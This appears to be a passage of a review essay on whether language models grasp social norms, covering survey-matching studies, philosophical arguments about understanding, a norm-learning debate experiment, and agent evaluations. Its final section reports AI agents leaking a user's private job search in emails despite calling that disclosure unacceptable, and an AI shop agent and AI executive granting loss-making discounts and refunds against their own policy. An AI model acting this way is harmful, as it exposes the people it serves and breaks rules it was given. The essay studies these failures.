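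In a test with 16 societies, the models understated the differences between societies, and asking in the local language closed between 22% and 69% of that gap, depending on the model. But the added differences did not always match the real ones. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the difference between their answers, whether asked in English or Arabic. When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their ratings for the United States. Someone who asks for advice without saying where she lives may therefore get advice that fits a model's picture of the United States.

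Models also had trouble estimating how norms had changed over time. The researchers asked them to estimate norms in 26 societies now and twenty years earlier. Always answering that people had become more permissive would have given the right direction of change for 56% of the scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right for 65%, and the other three models were right for 46% to 52%.

The survey did not use representative samples, and 70% of respondents in the average society were students. The sampling probably doesn't explain the poor results, because the students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples, and asking GPT-5 specifically about university students hardly improved its estimates. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 may do better, but Eriksson and colleagues did not test them.

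### Ownership disputes

People within one society also disagree, particularly when two people have a reasonable claim to the same thing. In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 42 ownership disputes and gave them to 108 participants recruited in China and to 24 language model configurations. In two of the disputes, somebody makes an object from another person's material, weaving a rabbit from grass or making a necklace from gold. Each respondent divided 100 points among the claimants according to how strongly the object belonged to each.

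To compare two answers, the researchers calculated what share of the points would have to move to make one match the other. If one person divides a rabbit 70–30 and another divides it 40–60, for example, 30 points would have to move, so the similarity is 0.70. The average similarity was 0.700 between two people, 0.698 between a person and a model, and 0.829 between two models.

One of the disputes shows why we can't conclude that a model judges ownership about as well as another person does. It concerned a tent that one partner had bought and both had used. One group of participants gave the buyer about 51 points and another gave the buyer all 100, while the models gave the buyer about 70, matching neither group.

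Suppose the two groups were the same size, with one answering 51 and the other 100. Two people picked at random would give the same answer half the time and differ by 49 points the other half, an average difference of 24.5. A model that answered 70 would differ by 19 points from one group and 30 from the other, which also averages 24.5. Any answer between 51 and 100 would score the same, so a model could be as similar to people as they are to one another while giving an answer that nobody gave.

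Xiao and colleagues therefore also compared patterns of agreement. People's answers reflected a single shared view in 18 of the 42 disputes and split into distinct groups in 14. The models' answers reflected a single view in 28 and split into groups in only 5. Sometimes the models' answers matched those of one human group. In a dispute about a sword forged from someone else's iron, one group of people gave the smith about 14 points and a larger group gave 70. The models also gave 70. Model answers could also split where people agreed. When someone uncovered a piece of amber but lost it to a wave before picking it up, people gave all 100 points to whoever found it next. One group of model answers gave the later finder 40 points, and another gave 70.

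Individual models also tended to divide things more evenly than people did. If every model proposes the same compromise, the answers leave out the views of people who reject compromise, even though an even division can look sensitive to both sides.

Some changes in the circumstances affected people and models differently. People gave the maker of an object 43 points less when it was a gold necklace than when it was a rabbit woven from grass, while the models gave the maker only 21 points less. People appear to have given more weight to the value of the material, and models to the work. But the objects also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of value. In another set of disputes, the models gave a later holder of an object 16 points more when others recognised that person as its owner, whereas people gave about 4 points less.

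The participants all came from one country, and the models gave their default answers. A model that gives the tent's buyer 70 points might still be able to report that people split into two groups if asked to describe the range of opinion. Xiao and colleagues suggest testing this. Until someone does, the study shows that disagreement is missing from the models' answers, but not whether the models know about it.

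### What happens after somebody breaks a norm

To predict how people will respond when a man pushes into a queue, a model has to know the norm and who feels entitled to enforce it. For *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) collected 450 everyday violations from Reddit, such as a man who wears his friend's and his brother's underwear. They asked 871 raters and six language models how close friends and family, more distant acquaintances, or strangers would respond and how they should respond.

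The raters often expected people to do nothing. That answer made up 22% of responses for close friends and family, 38% for acquaintances and 60% for strangers. Verbal or physical confrontation fell from 35% to 12.5% and then 8% across the same groups. The models generally predicted more intervention than the raters did, especially gossip and verbal confrontation. Some models did predict more inaction for strangers, but the open-source models overestimated gossip among acquaintances by up to 66%.

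The models also differed from people on what observers *should* do. Compared with their predictions of what observers would do, their answers shifted from gossip towards confronting the offender, while people still preferred restraint. Models also predicted less shame and guilt among the offender's family and close friends, with these making up only 4–11% of the emotions they predicted, compared with about 19% of those that raters expected. A mother who is ashamed of what her son did may quietly apologise for him or pay for the damage, and a model that predicts only anger from her is unlikely to predict this.

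Rai and colleagues asked American raters to predict how people would react, but did not observe actual reactions. People may overestimate how often others punish, in which case the models would be even further from what happens. However, agreement between raters was only moderate, and some scenarios had just three raters. Possible causes of the models' harshness include training text that contains more outrage than restraint, and safety training that rewards clear condemnation. Rai and colleagues tested neither, but the first seems likely to play some part, since people rarely post about rudeness they decided to ignore.

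### Traces of institutions in language

Text may also reflect how well a country's institutions work. In a city where officials ignore applications until someone pays them, residents might come to regard a small bribe as a fee. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested whether models pick up such attitudes from the languages they learn. Six models rated moral dilemmas in nine languages. The languages ranged from Danish, with a score of 89 on an index where higher numbers mean less perceived corruption, to Bengali, with 23. If models do pick up these attitudes, their ratings should vary more between languages for bribery and tax evasion than for private wrongs such as deceiving a friend.

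The first experiment, with 48,128 ratings of dilemmas that named the institutional issue openly, showed no such effect. The second added dilemmas that involved institutions only implicitly. Ratings of these varied significantly more between languages than ratings of private dilemmas did (p = 0.007). But Powdthavee's main preregistered test, which compared the implicit dilemmas with the explicit ones, was not significant (p = 0.086). The difference between two languages' ratings was also not significantly correlated with the difference between their institutions (r = 0.158, p = 0.206).

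Powdthavee suggests that explicit wording triggers a uniform response from safety training, and that this response hides differences the models have learned. This is plausible, but the main test doesn't confirm it. Another test found that the link with institutions was significantly stronger for implicit dilemmas than for explicit ones (p = 0.036). The reported p-value matches a formula that treats the 36 language pairs as independent, but they come from only nine languages, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. A link did appear when Powdthavee excluded Chinese, but he decided to do this after seeing the results.

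The study also compared the models' ratings with measures of corruption, the rule of law and press freedom, rather than with the views of people who speak the languages. Even a clear result would have shown only that a model's moral judgements vary with the language of the question, not that its judgements in Bengali resemble those of Bengali speakers.

### Probing for values

Survey answers don't show how a model arrived at them. Researchers can study a model's internal activity by training a probe, a simple formula meant to detect a concept in that activity. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ten values, including equality, courage, curiosity and rest, in six small open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

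For each value, the researchers had GPT-4o write 800 sentences, half of them relevant to the value and half irrelevant, and then a short interpretation of each sentence. GPT-4o also scored each token (a word or part of a word) in these interpretations from 0 to 6 for its relevance to the value. When one of the small models reads a token, a layer of its network produces a list of numbers, x. The probe turns them into a score:

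score = max(0, w · x + b)

Here w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts both to bring the probe's scores close to GPT-4o's. The weights define a direction in the network's activity that is associated with the value. The probes generally worked best in the middle layers.

The researchers trained the probes on abstract discussions of values, then tested them on descriptions of particular events. One example describes children who find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it, but doesn't use the word "curiosity". In all six models, probes tended to score events higher when they matched the value the probe was trained to detect than when they matched a different one. The probes did the same with the reasoning behind decisions.

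These results show that the models' activity contains information about the ten values, which can be extracted with a very simple formula, and that this information carries over from abstract discussion to stories. They do not show that a model has the human concept of equality. GPT-4o supplied the labels, so the probe detects whatever GPT-4o counts as equality. A probe might also rely on something that usually accompanies a value, as mentions of food accompany satiety. Zhang and colleagues found that the probes' scores for the events closely matched ratings by three more advanced language models. But those are language models too, and the American survey suggests that models share mistakes.

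A probe can also find information that the network never uses. To test whether the model used it, the researchers added a multiple of w to the activity while the model was reading. This changed which of two actions the model chose and whether it judged that an event involved the value, but not its judgements about abstract descriptions of the value. They conclude that the models' abstract values act as stable anchors, but the way they selected cases may explain the result instead. For events and choices, they kept only cases where the model did not already have a firm answer. If most of the abstract descriptions were clear-cut, those descriptions would have been harder to shift anyway.

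The intervention is better evidence than the probe alone that the model uses what the probe detects, but all ten values are broad, and none is an institution such as ownership. The output of a probe for who owns a bicycle would have to change when the bicycle is sold, but not when it is lent or stolen. If all its training examples were sentences such as "her bicycle is outside", the probe might learn only to detect the word "her".

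### Typical opinion and unwritten practice

Models are strongest on the typical opinion in a society, which people express repeatedly in writing. They are weaker on how societies differ, and their answers tend to leave out disagreement within a society. The evidence on differences between societies is stronger, because it covers 90 societies and the researchers registered their prediction in advance. The evidence on disagreement comes mainly from 108 people, though Rai and colleagues also found that models' answers about emotions varied less than people's.

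Current models are probably also weak on norms that people seldom put into words, such as letting a stranger's rudeness pass. Some of these norms apply to physical tasks. A dinner guest who asks for a glass expects a clean one, even if a used glass is nearer. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can use such norms to work out which object a person means in tasks such as tidying and serving. Even the strongest models struggled to do so consistently.

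These weaknesses matter more for some uses of the models than for others. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, proposes using language models to estimate how ordinary people judge what is reasonable, and repeats three published studies of negligence, consent and contracts with models in place of participants. Such estimates might be useful to a court that wanted to know the typical view in a well-documented society, but less useful to one that wanted to know whether reasonable people could disagree. In the dispute about the tent, one group thought the partners' claims were about equal, and the other thought the tent belonged to the buyer alone. An estimate of 70 points would wrongly suggest that people favour the buyer but think the other partner has some claim.

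## Does understanding an institution require taking part in it?

A language model can report what people think of queue-jumpers and tent owners, although it has never queued or owned a tent. Some argue that such an outsider can describe an institution but cannot understand it, because understanding comes from living under its rules. Others argue that people often master practices they have never taken part in, so a machine might too. The two sides usually have different kinds of understanding in mind, and a recent experiment with language models tests one of those kinds.

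### Hart's observer

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart imagines a man who has watched a busy junction for some time. He says only that when the light turns red, the traffic will probably stop, as someone might say that dark clouds mean rain. His predictions are good, but he misses that the drivers treat a red light as a reason to stop.

The observer has missed Hart's distinction between a habit, such as visiting the bakery before noon, and a rule, such as queueing there. Hart thinks a social rule exists where people criticise deviations, regard that criticism as justified, and treat the behaviour as a standard for themselves and others. He calls this attitude to a rule the internal point of view.

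The observer could also record what happens to drivers who don't stop, and learn to predict the horns and the fines. But he would still see a fine as something that tends to follow a certain movement of a car, which makes unusual cases hard to predict. Suppose a driver crosses on red to let an ambulance through. People who see the light as a reason to stop can weigh it against a better reason to move, so they don't sound their horns. The observer would have to learn this exception from examples, and would need new examples when the lights failed and a passer-by began directing the traffic.

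Hart allows that someone can understand a rule without accepting it. He describes another observer, who doesn't accept the rules himself but reports that the drivers do, and explains how they regard them. An atheist historian, for example, can explain in this way why men took off their hats in church. Hart's argument therefore counts against a model that tracks only behaviour. It gives a reason to think a world model should represent people's attitudes to their rules, but no reason to think the model has to share them.

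In *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), the philosopher Peter Winch argued that a rule determines what counts as doing the same thing again, and so what counts as a mistake. He thought an investigator needs the practice's own standards to judge either. For example, a sociologist who sees two men kneel and murmur needs religious criteria to decide whether both are praying. Winch also remarked that a person could know how likely each word is to occur in Chinese without understanding Chinese, or even realising that it was a language.

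Winch made that remark long before a statistical model could answer questions in Chinese and correct a learner's mistakes, though it sounds like a judgment on language models. He also let scholars use concepts that participants lack, such as the economist's "liquidity preference", provided the scholars tied them to concepts that business people use. His argument requires an investigator to learn a practice's standards, but it leaves open whether someone could learn them entirely from texts.

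### Obligations on paper

John Haugeland, another philosopher, thought that even reading required something computers lacked. "The trouble with artificial intelligence", he wrote in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), "is that computers don't give a damn." He argued that many ordinary stories make sense only to a reader who cares about who he or she is. Suppose a man who has missed three loan payments stops answering the telephone, even to his sister. A model could predict this, but on Haugeland's view it would not understand the man's shame, because it has no self-respect to lose.

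No amount of data about debtors would answer this objection, because it is about caring. But a system might have a working concept of debt without caring about anyone's debts, much as the bicycle thief has a working concept of ownership without caring about the owner's claim. Haugeland could reply that the thief draws on his experience of having belongings to lose. Human cases cannot settle this, because every person has something to lose.

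Ceresa and Ceresa (2026) argue in *The Democratic Ontology Deficit* that next-token prediction teaches a language model the form of civic speech without the obligations. When a judge says "I sentence you to ten years", the words bind because of who says them, with what authority and with what consequences. Someone on an internet forum can type the same words about a case in the news, and training gives the model the same task for both texts. In the paper's example, a student, a teacher and a principal each ask for help after a fight at school. A model can answer all three fluently and still treat the district's discipline policy as optional advice.

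The words a judge uses to sentence someone do not carry the judge's authority by themselves, since a forum user could write the same words without sending anyone to prison. But other texts contain plenty of evidence of that authority. Court reports record who passed sentence, and newspapers record who went to prison. A model that has to predict such texts would do better if it distinguished the judge from the forum user. However, training cannot place the model under the obligations it reads about, so it can read employment contracts without owing anyone work.

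Ceresa and Ceresa also tested three open models, Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. As with the probes for values described earlier, they used contrasting examples to find a direction in each model's activity associated with a concept. They then measured how far the activity pointed in that direction when the model read about situations that called for judgement, with no civic framing. Honesty scored 0.707, but a person's civic role scored −0.047. Honesty scored higher in Llama 3, at 0.905, but the civic measures were no better.

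Ceresa and Ceresa conclude that the models by default treat people as independent individuals rather than as holders of roles. The scores fit that conclusion but do not show that the models lack the concept of a role. A model might represent a principal's duties well but fail to use that knowledge until someone mentions that a principal is asking. Ceresa and Ceresa also report that the models recognise civic reasoning as a category. The models are also small and date from 2023 and 2024.

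### The octopus and the ants

Ceresa and Ceresa draw on the best-known argument that text alone is not enough for understanding, which comes from the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In their thought experiment, from *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place.

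The octopus handles small talk well. When the islander invents a coconut catapult and describes how to build it, the octopus can still get by with the praise such messages usually receive. But when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to say, because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between linguistic forms and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns things outside language. They conclude that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

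Current language models would give the islander sensible advice, because they have learned from far more than two people's messages. Bender and Koller could reply that the advice comes from writers who knew about bears.

Suppose the islanders use the institution of promising and agree that whoever sees a ship first will light a fire to attract it for both of them. This promise consists almost entirely of messages, so the octopus has access to much more of it than it has of the bear. It could learn that a broken promise brings angry messages and that an apology helps. But if the octopus promised to light a fire, the islander would be relying on someone who couldn't light one and couldn't be held responsible for failing to.

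Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, answer a narrower version of the argument from form. They ask whether a model's words refer to anything, and note that Bender and Koller are concerned instead with learning meaning. They start with ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", although the ants have not said anything about anyone.

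Suppose that Luke, who is taking a logic class, reads that sentence in a short article and texts it to a friend. The sentence is false, since Kurt Gödel proved the result. Luke's only substantive belief about Giuseppe Peano is therefore wrong about Peano but true of Gödel. Luke has still said something false about Peano. The name he used refers to Peano because he took it from a community whose use of it leads back to Peano. Philosophers call this view externalism because it makes reference depend on facts outside the speaker's head.

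A language model's training text has the same history as the sentence Luke read. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history could connect the model's words to the world even if the model had no access to the world itself. They add Hilary Putnam's argument that people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms, because they defer to people who can. Words for institutions often work like this. A tenant who can't explain what a freehold is can still complain about the freeholder, and leave the explanation to a lawyer.

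Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that models' words refer. Whether they do depends on whether a model belongs to a speech community, and perhaps on whether it can intend, even implicitly, to use words as that community does. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues for the second condition. A speaker can intend to refer to something without knowing anything about its nature. Luke knows very little, but he intends to talk about whoever people call Peano. Externalism therefore does not show that reference is possible without intentions.

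Luke's case also shows how little reference requires. A model's word "marriage" could refer to marriage even if the model believed that marriages lapsed after seven years. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument removes an objection to the idea that a model could talk about institutions, but it does not show that the model can predict people's behaviour, or that it can represent, use or respect their concepts.

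In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) accept much the same account of where a model's words get their content, but advise against calling the model's apparent competence understanding. In their formal account, people can check claims against both texts and their own experience of the world. A model can use only texts, and it relies on content that people have already connected to the world. Floridi et al. therefore regard its apparent competence as borrowed from human experience and norms.

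Models have begun to affect the community they learned from. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, cite an estimate that language models processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. They argue that machine-made phrases can become part of how people speak, whether or not the machine means anything by them, but that the phrases gain authority only when people and institutions adopt them. A model can therefore contribute to a linguistic practice without any standing to decide what counts as correct.

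### Talking like a physicist

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans offer a human example of understanding without practice. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), they distinguish people who can contribute to a field from people who have mastered its language and can discuss it with specialists. They call the second ability interactional expertise. A good manager of a research laboratory or an experienced science journalist may have it without being able to run the experiments.

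Collins tested his own interactional expertise. He had spent more than thirty years among physicists who search for gravitational waves, but he was not one of them. He and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven questions about the field in writing. Nine researchers then compared the two sets of answers and tried to identify the physicist. Seven said they couldn't tell, and the other two chose Collins.

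This was one man answering seven questions, but other tests fit the explanation. Judges struggled to tell colour-blind people from people with normal colour vision, even when they could ask about colours. Judges found it easier to identify people who were pretending to have perfect pitch. Collins and Evans think this is because colour-blind people grow up surrounded by talk about colour, while most people seldom hear those with perfect pitch discuss what they hear.

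These results count against the claim that people must practise something to understand it. A judge who has never married can understand divorce well enough to decide what is fair to both spouses. The results provide less support for the claim that people can gain such understanding from text alone. Collins and Evans think that interactional expertise comes from long conversation with specialists, and that reading their publications is not enough. A reader of physics journals might take seriously a paper that everyone in the field ignores, because the journals don't record what physicists say about it to each other.

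Collins also had much in common with the physicists before he met them. Like him, they made promises, stood in queues and worried about their reputations. His success shows that someone who already takes part in many institutions can learn another by talking, but it does not show what a system that had never taken part in any could learn.

### Rules without an obvious purpose

Even a model that had learned every rule in its training text would have trouble with a new workplace or a changed custom. In *Alignment is social* (2025), the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues that an AI system needs normative competence, the ability to enter an unfamiliar group and work out which behaviour the group accepts. She claims that people could do this in any human community at any time in history. She contrasts this with a system that had learned that it is bad to draw only white men and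 applied that rule when drawing German soldiers of 1943. She says a human illustrator would have had a good reason for such a picture or would have asked what it was for.

Guessing a rule's purpose can help a newcomer discover the rule. Most groups, for example, have some rule about sharing food because they would struggle without one. But many rules have no such purpose. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule "silly" if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, but stresses that the rule may matter a great deal to the people who follow it.

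Their main example comes from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow over a fire, and keep the arrows warm. Ethnographers counted 402 arrows on nine hunting trips, and the men used 9 of them. They shot most of the game with a shotgun. An AI told to learn arrow-making might conclude that arrows with bright feathers would fly just as well and that nobody needed so many arrows.

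An AI that only counted how many Awá men use dark feathers on their arrows would describe the arrows correctly but misunderstand the Awá. One man decorated his arrows with bright feathers and made them 2.3 metres long, when the usual length was 1.4 to 1.7 metres. The others mocked him, and he was the only man who did not socialise with the rest of the village. Hart would look for this kind of evidence, because the mockery can show whether using dark feathers is a rule or a habit, which counting the men who use them cannot.

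Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also used simulations to study why groups might keep silly rules. Each simulated group had 100 members, some who always punished violations and some who never did. When an important rule came up, a member gained 1 if the bystander was a punisher and lost 1 if not. Silly rules brought no gain or loss, but members could learn from them who was willing to punish. Members could leave if they came to think too few others would enforce the group's rules.

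A member estimates the share of punishers as α/(α + β), where α counts the punishers she expects or has met and β counts the non-punishers. Suppose the true share is 80%, but a bad week has left her with α = 2 and β = 3. Her estimate is 0.4, below the 0.5 at which membership becomes worthwhile if enforcement is no burden. If one important rule comes up and she meets one punisher, her estimate rises only to 3/6, or 0.5. If nine silly rules also come up, she might meet eight punishers and two non-punishers across the ten rules, which would raise her estimate to 10/15, or 0.67.

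In the simulations, groups with many silly rules recovered better from false alarms about enforcement. They also broke up faster when there really were too few punishers, so members wasted less time in a failing group. But these benefits depended on signalling a willingness to punish reducing a punisher's payoff only slightly. If 95% of interactions concern silly rules, one in 20 is important. When each signal reduced the payoff by 0.02, a punisher lost 0.4 per important interaction, and groups with many silly rules quickly collapsed. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extended the idea to agents that learn their behaviour through reinforcement.

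The simulations give a possible reason why groups tend to have rules like the Awá's rule about smoking feathers, and so why an AI that worked only from a rule's purpose would often make mistakes. They do not show why the Awá themselves smoke their feathers.

### A newcomer in a debate

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) used arbitrary rules to test normative competence in language models. A newcomer joined two other AI agents to discuss difficult multiple-choice questions. The agents first answered separately, then revised their answers over three rounds after reading one another's reasoning. The two established agents followed a hidden rule. They shared their answers if the newcomer's message also followed it, and otherwise replied only "No response."

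The newcomer was a small model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, so the others' reasoning could help it a lot. Nobody told it the rule, and over 50 questions it went from mainly watching the others to taking part more and more.

Wynn and colleagues used 48 rules unrelated to the questions. Thirty-eight were instructions such as including a musical note, writing fewer than 30 words or ending with a farewell. The other ten used invented words, such as beginning with "gramblix" or writing "drendal" instead of "and". The rules were meant to prevent a model from succeeding by recalling norms it already knew, as it can in surveys about buses and churches. Some rules were still familiar, such as beginning with a greeting or "Great question!", because models have read countless messages that begin that way. But they couldn't have learned from their training that this group required such an opening.

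One version of the newcomer had only a memory of its last ten debates. It rarely learned to follow the rule and answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly, well below the score of a newcomer that received replies unconditionally. Wynn and colleagues report that this version also largely failed when it ran on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet.

They then added what they call a normative module, in which a language model edits the newcomer's message before it goes out. They tried four designs:

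- Direct Edit rewrites the message to match the patterns in the established agents' conversations.
- Infer + Edit first describes the rule in a sentence or two, and then applies the description.
- Theory of Mind keeps a record of what each agent seems to believe about the rule and revises its guess after each debate.
- Contrastive compares messages that received replies with messages that did not, and looks for the difference.

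All four designs helped, but unevenly. Direct Edit did best, following the rule about 61% of the time on average. Infer + Edit followed the rule 63% of the time on Gemma 4 31B but only 6% on the smaller Qwen3 8B. Rules that required a single insertion were easiest, and rules that required an exact count were among the hardest. One rule required using the word "true" exactly twice, and the modules followed it in only about 6% of cases. Some of those failures may come from miscounting rather than from failing to identify the rule.

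Other failures are harder to explain this way. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit followed the rule to begin with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but the rule to begin with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time. The rules have the same form, so a system with a general ability to infer such rules should follow both about equally well.

The comparison with the memory-only newcomer is hard to interpret because the instructions also differed. That newcomer's instructions told it to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others would not engage, but never mentioned a rule. The instructions for Infer + Edit and Contrastive said that the group had one, and those for Contrastive even suggested looking for required symbols and "silly" conventions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from knowing that there was a rule to find. Hadfield's talk had left open whether a newcomer would need such a prompt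 or would notice the punishment by itself.

### Copying habits along with the rule

A further test brought Hart's distinction into the experiment. Wynn and colleagues gave individual established agents habits that the group did not enforce. For example, the rule might be to include a lightning bolt, while one agent also liked to include a star. The difference appears only in how the agents respond:

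| Newcomer's message | Response |
|---|---|
| Lightning bolt and star | Answers shared |
| Lightning bolt only | Answers shared |
| Star only | "No response." |
| Neither | "No response." |

The newcomers often copied the habits as well as the rule, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the rule. Those that followed the rule best also tended to copy the habits most. In one case, the rule required a lightning bolt, but the Theory of Mind module inferred that every message also needed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". In another, the rule required a star, but the Contrastive module inferred "velmish" instead. The two designs that gave the most weight to refusals still copied the habits, though somewhat less than Infer + Edit did.

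Copying everything is reasonable if doing so carries no penalty. A newcomer that includes both symbols always gets a reply, and it could find out whether the star was necessary only by leaving it out and risking a refusal. Direct Edit was also following its instructions, which were to match the patterns it saw.

Wynn and colleagues therefore made copying a disadvantage. They limited messages to 200 words, told the newcomer and its module about the limit, and gave the established agents habits such as opening with a sonnet. If the newcomers had understood which behaviour the group enforced, they could have dropped the sonnet and kept the lightning bolt. Instead, nearly all of them followed the rule less often and answered fewer questions correctly. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the models inside the modules, both measures fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues take these falls as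 a sign that the newcomers kept copying. They contrast this with experiments in which young children copied fewer pointless actions when copying put them at a disadvantage.

However, the children faced different tasks, and Wynn and colleagues did not ask any people to join the debates. A person who had to write "drendal" for "and" while answering an expert-level question might struggle too. The experiment was also considerably limited in other ways, since it used one small newcomer and one set of exam questions, the group's rules were already stable, and all the rules concerned the surface of a text. The detailed results come from modules running on GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 31B, so more capable models might do better. The experiment is good evidence that these systems confused rules with habits, but it does not show that language models in general must do so.

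### Precedent, sanction and acceptance

How surprising these failures are depends on how people learn norms. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, model a person's mind as something like a language model that completes patterns. In their theory, a person acts by answering the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?", and people reproduce conventions, such as greeting one another with a handshake, because of the weight of precedent.

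Leibo and colleagues also define norms by the sanctions behind them, but they treat a sanction mainly as information. If someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the prime minister never hears it, but the friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave. They conjecture that newcomers will adopt a group's norms, and expect them to do so by observing such sanctions.

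The memory-only newcomer did not adopt the group's norm, but this does not clearly refute Leibo and colleagues' theory. In that theory, people also change gradually through repeated experience, while the newcomer's network stayed fixed and its memory held only ten debates. The established agents also never broke their own rule, so the newcomer never saw another agent refused, whereas a new employee usually learns a good deal from watching colleagues get into trouble.

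The copying of habits fits the theory better. Someone who follows precedent tends to copy whatever others do, and needs sanctions to learn which parts are compulsory. The newcomers had plenty of precedents but made poor use of the refusals.

An earlier version of the theory, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), notes that appropriate behaviour among family and friends depends on the history of those particular people. The rule about the late grandfather's chair comes from such a history rather than from a widely shared norm.

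Leibo and colleagues disagree with Hart about whether a newcomer that has learned to respond to sanctions still lacks anything. In their view, giving and accepting reasons is itself a norm that varies between communities, so a newcomer that responded to precedent and sanctions as people do would lack nothing. On Hart's account, such a newcomer might still treat the lightning bolt only as something required to get a reply, like a driver who slows down only for speed cameras.

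Wynn and colleagues' experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the newcomer never has to enforce the rule. Adding a second newcomer could test this. If the first newcomer refused to answer messages without a lightning bolt, but answered those that lacked only a star, it would be treating the lightning bolt as a standard for others as well as itself. Even then, it might only be copying the refusals, as it had copied the stars.

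## Do AI agents respect the rules they can describe?

The newcomers in Wynn and colleagues' debates often broke rules they had not worked out. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser, can also break a rule that it states correctly when asked. To tell these failures apart, researchers need to know both what the agent did and how it describes the rule.

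### The email to the manager

*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured both whether AI models can describe privacy rules and whether they follow them when acting as agents. In its main example, an agent writes an email to John's manager on John's behalf. It first reads his calendar, which shows that he has been talking to other companies about a new job. John hasn't told the agent to keep this quiet, but a human assistant would know to leave it out.

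The researchers used a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, which holds that whether it is proper to share information depends on what the information is, whom it concerns, who sends it, who receives it and how it is passed on. Changing any one of these can change the answer. For example, the agent could have mentioned the news freely if it had found it in the transcript of a meeting that the manager attended.

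Shao and colleagues collected 493 cases in which sharing information would break a privacy norm, using American regulations, research on vulnerable groups and suggestions from paid participants. They turned each case into a simulated task in which an agent had already read the relevant messages and calendar entries and only had to write the final email or post. They asked each model whether sharing the information was acceptable. Separately, they had it write the message and used a small language model to judge whether the message revealed the information.

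| Model | Correct answers | Messages that leaked | Messages that leaked after an instruction to protect privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.6% | 26.4% | 24.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.8% | 38.3% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.3% | 36.5% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.4% | 21.3% | 20.5% |

GPT-4 answered 12 of the 493 questions wrongly and leaked information in 130 cases. Even if it leaked in all 12 cases it answered wrongly, it also leaked in at least 118 cases where it had called the same disclosure unacceptable. By the same reasoning, Claude 3 Sonnet did so in at least 188 cases.

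The smallest model in the table, Llama 3 8B, showed the opposite mismatch. It usually said that sharing was acceptable, yet it leaked least, partly because it did the job badly. For instance, it told the recipient to look at the user's notes page instead of answering.

The questions may overstate what the better models knew. The correct answer was always "no", so a model that objected to sharing anything personal would have scored 100%. A fairer test would include acceptable disclosures, such as the news from the meeting. The questions also named the sensitive item, while an agent writing an email had to notice it among everything else it had read, so some leaks could be oversights.

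Each agent wrote a "thought" before acting, and the instruction to protect privacy made stronger models more likely to mention privacy there. Some of them then leaked the information anyway, so not every leak happened because the model overlooked privacy. The instruction to be useful to the recipient may have outweighed the concern, or the model may have written about privacy without this affecting the email.

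The leak rates are out of date because the models come from 2023 and 2024. Shao and colleagues also deliberately built cases that were likely to cause trouble. The comparison between answers and actions is still useful because it shows that a model can score high on questions about norms and frequently break those same norms.

### A shop run by a language model

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, had to manage the stock, set prices and try to avoid bankruptcy. It lost money, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

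Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius ran on newer models and had better tools and a chief executive, another AI agent called Seymour Cash. The shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks, but the two agents still made mistakes about prices, contracts and employment, apparently for different reasons.

Some of the early bad prices came from missing information, so Anthropic changed the inventory system to always show Claudius what it had paid for an item. Others came from customer pressure. After Cash announced that nothing should sell at a margin below 50% and that it had to approve every financial decision, discounts fell by about 80%. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which lost the shop all the revenue from a sale, while discounts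 lost only part of it. Cash had written the policy itself, so it is unlikely that it didn't know the rules. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful made them decide like a friend who wants to be nice.

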